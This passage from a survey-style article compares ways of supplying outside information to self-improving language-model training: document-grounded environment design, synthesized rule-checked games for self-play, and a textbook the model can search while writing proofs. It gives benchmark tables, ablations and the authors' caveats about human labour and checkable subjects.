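If the model succeeds with or without the hint, the environment is too easy, and if it fails even with the hint, the environment is too hard or broken. A large improvement with the hint suggests that the model can learn the task. The rest of the reward favors environments in which the model wins about half the time. A memory of earlier environments provides difficult ones to use as the basis for variations.

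The passages come from 15,000 mathematics and science documents. Without them, the designer soon repeated itself, at one point writing the same maze task 41 times in a row. By the Vendi score, 100 environments designed with the passages were as varied as 68 distinct ones, compared with 4 for those designed without them.

The table shows results for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. The first column is the average over four categories of procedural puzzles, which are fairly close to the training environments. The second is the average over two years of AIME, the science test GPQA, and LiveCodeBench.

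| Training | Puzzles | Mathematics, science and programming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 62.2% |
| Full method | 51.5% | 65.1% |
| Without documents | 43.8% | 63.3% |
| Without the memory | 43.4% | 63.1% |
| Fixed environments written by GPT-5.5 from documents | 43.6% | 62.4% |
| Fixed set of environments written by people | 46.3% | 59.8% |

The documents account for about three-fifths of the gain in each column, so they improved transfer roughly in proportion to performance on familiar kinds of task, although the gain on the more distant tests was much smaller. Documents alone are not enough, since the fixed environments that GPT-5.5 wrote from them barely improved scores on the distant tests.

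The documents, some of which were science textbooks, may also have added facts. The model could learn facts from a passage through the environment it wrote. Its GPQA score rose by 5.4 points with the documents and 1.4 points without them. But this difference is uncertain, because GPQA is a small test and Liu and colleagues used these same tests to choose the best checkpoint of each version to report.

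The advantage of Liu and colleagues' method over human-written environments also depends on the model. On the distant tests, the method and the human-written set gave almost identical averages for the models with 4 billion parameters (51.1% and 51.2%) and 8 billion (63.6% and 63.4%). The method was clearly ahead at 30 billion, partly because training on the human-written set lowered that model's scores.

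### The rules of a game

Earlier self-play methods that used game rules for scoring had only a few hand-written games. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates many more from three templates, which cover placing pieces on a grid, betting and negotiating. A language model fills in the rules of a new game, while fixed code hides private information and determines the winner. A model from a different family then implements the same rules independently, and the program rejects the game if the two versions ever produce different outcomes. This produced 26 new games. Together with the three original games, and with changes to rules, sizes and notation, they make 336 variants.

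In training, the model first imitates recorded games in which a larger model, Qwen3-32B, plays against itself and explains its reasoning. It then plays against itself and learns from the results. The table shows the average over 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning, none of which are games.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
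| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1% | 47.9% | 48.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 65.1% | 65.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from imitating a stronger model rather than from the rules of the games. Training on recordings of the same teacher solving ordinary reasoning problems raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average to 60.8%, almost as high as the games did. When Li and colleagues kept the moves but removed the teacher's reasoning, the average fell to 28.8%.

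The games still mattered, since increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23 while keeping the number of recorded games the same raised the average from 59.1% to 63.5%. The 4-billion-parameter model also scored higher in mathematics after imitating games (45.7%) than after imitating a mixture that was 43% competition mathematics (40.6%). Li and colleagues point out that many of the betting and negotiation games require arithmetic. Mistral, however, averaged 5.8 points higher with ordinary problems than with games.

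The self-play stage is the better test of what rules add, and it added only 0.3 to 2.8 points. For the 4-billion-parameter model, about three-fifths of the gain came from the three logic tests, which most resemble decisions in the games. The result also depended on how the training algorithm calculated advantages, so reliable marking alone did not ensure transfer. With an older method, self-play on the same games added only 0.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and slightly lowered the scores of Mistral and GLM.

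### A book to consult

All of these supplements act only during training. A book can also help when the model answers a question, and training may teach the model how to use one. Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, collected 5,183 proof exercises from 158 mathematics textbooks. While working on an exercise, the model can look at the book's table of contents, search the book and read sections. The book it sees contains no solutions.

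A separate language model rewards each finished proof by comparing it with the withheld solution, so the model is not training on its own signals. The useful baselines are models that received the same kind of reward but had either no book or a fixed selection of pages provided in advance. The last two columns show results on tests outside mathematics. BrowseComp-Plus requires repeated searches through a collection of documents, and CL-bench requires learning new rules or facts from a supplied text.

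| What the model had in training | Proofs, before training | Proofs, after training | BrowseComp-Plus | CL-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | | 50.2% | 14.8% |
| No book | 55.7% | 68.5% | 48.6% | 16.2% |
| Sections found by a search | 62.2% | 73.1% | 49.9% | 15.5% |
| Sections in book order, up to a length limit | 56.7% | 72.2% | 49.4% | 14.9% |
| The section the exercise came from | 60.9% | 71.0% | 48.2% | 14.4% |
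| Free use of the book | 51.5% | 79.5% | 51.9% | 17.1% |

Free use of the book gave the lowest accuracy on proofs before training and the highest afterwards. Training with free use also raised scores by 1.7 points on BrowseComp-Plus and 2.3 points on CL-bench. All three versions of training with fixed pages lowered BrowseComp-Plus scores, and their effects on CL-bench ranged from −0.4 to +0.7 points. These results suggest that skill in choosing what to read carries over to other tasks, though the gains are small. Both tests also involve finding or using information in long texts, so they are closer to the training than their subjects suggest.

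Much of the improvement on proofs did not depend on having the book. Without any book, the trained model solved 71.7% of the exercises, up from 55.7% before training. With a different textbook on the same subject, it solved 75.2%, so it had not just learned to use particular books.

Training also had to reward reading, because otherwise the model learned to ignore the book. When Kong and colleagues rewarded only correct proofs, the share of attempts in which the model opened the book fell from 36.9% to 6.7%, probably because it could now solve more exercises unaided. After they added a bonus for correct proofs that used the book and gave less credit for pointless lookups, the share rose to 58.4% and accuracy rose from 74.9% to 79.5%.

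### Human labour and checkable subjects

Each supplement seems either to require the human labour that self-improvement was meant to avoid or to limit training to subjects where a computer can check the answers. The experiments partly support this. People wrote the questions, documents and textbooks, and Kong and colleagues needed a solution to every exercise. Both the proof check and the synthesized games also relied on 32-billion-parameter models to help train smaller ones, but the strongest available model would have no stronger model to learn from.

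The labour of supplying outside information need not grow with the amount of training. Three game templates yielded hundreds of variants, and a proof checker can check any number of proofs. People had already written many of the documents and questions for other purposes. The benefits can extend beyond checkable subjects. Wang and colleagues' mathematics questions also raised scores on general tests, without anyone checking the answers.

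Checking answers through Lean works best where correct answers exist but take a lot of work to obtain, and less well for problems at the edge of what models can do. Chen and colleagues' translator produced a valid Lean statement for 97.1% of the problems in miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, but for only 66.7% of those from AIME 2025. A failed translation does not reward a wrong answer, but it leaves the model with only the fallback. The check is therefore available less often on harder problems, where votes most need checking.

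In subjects that depend on facts, a proof checker cannot supply the facts a model lacks. Documents and books can, but they don't show whether the model reasons correctly about those facts. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, checking the reasoning still required human-written solutions and another model to compare the proofs with them.
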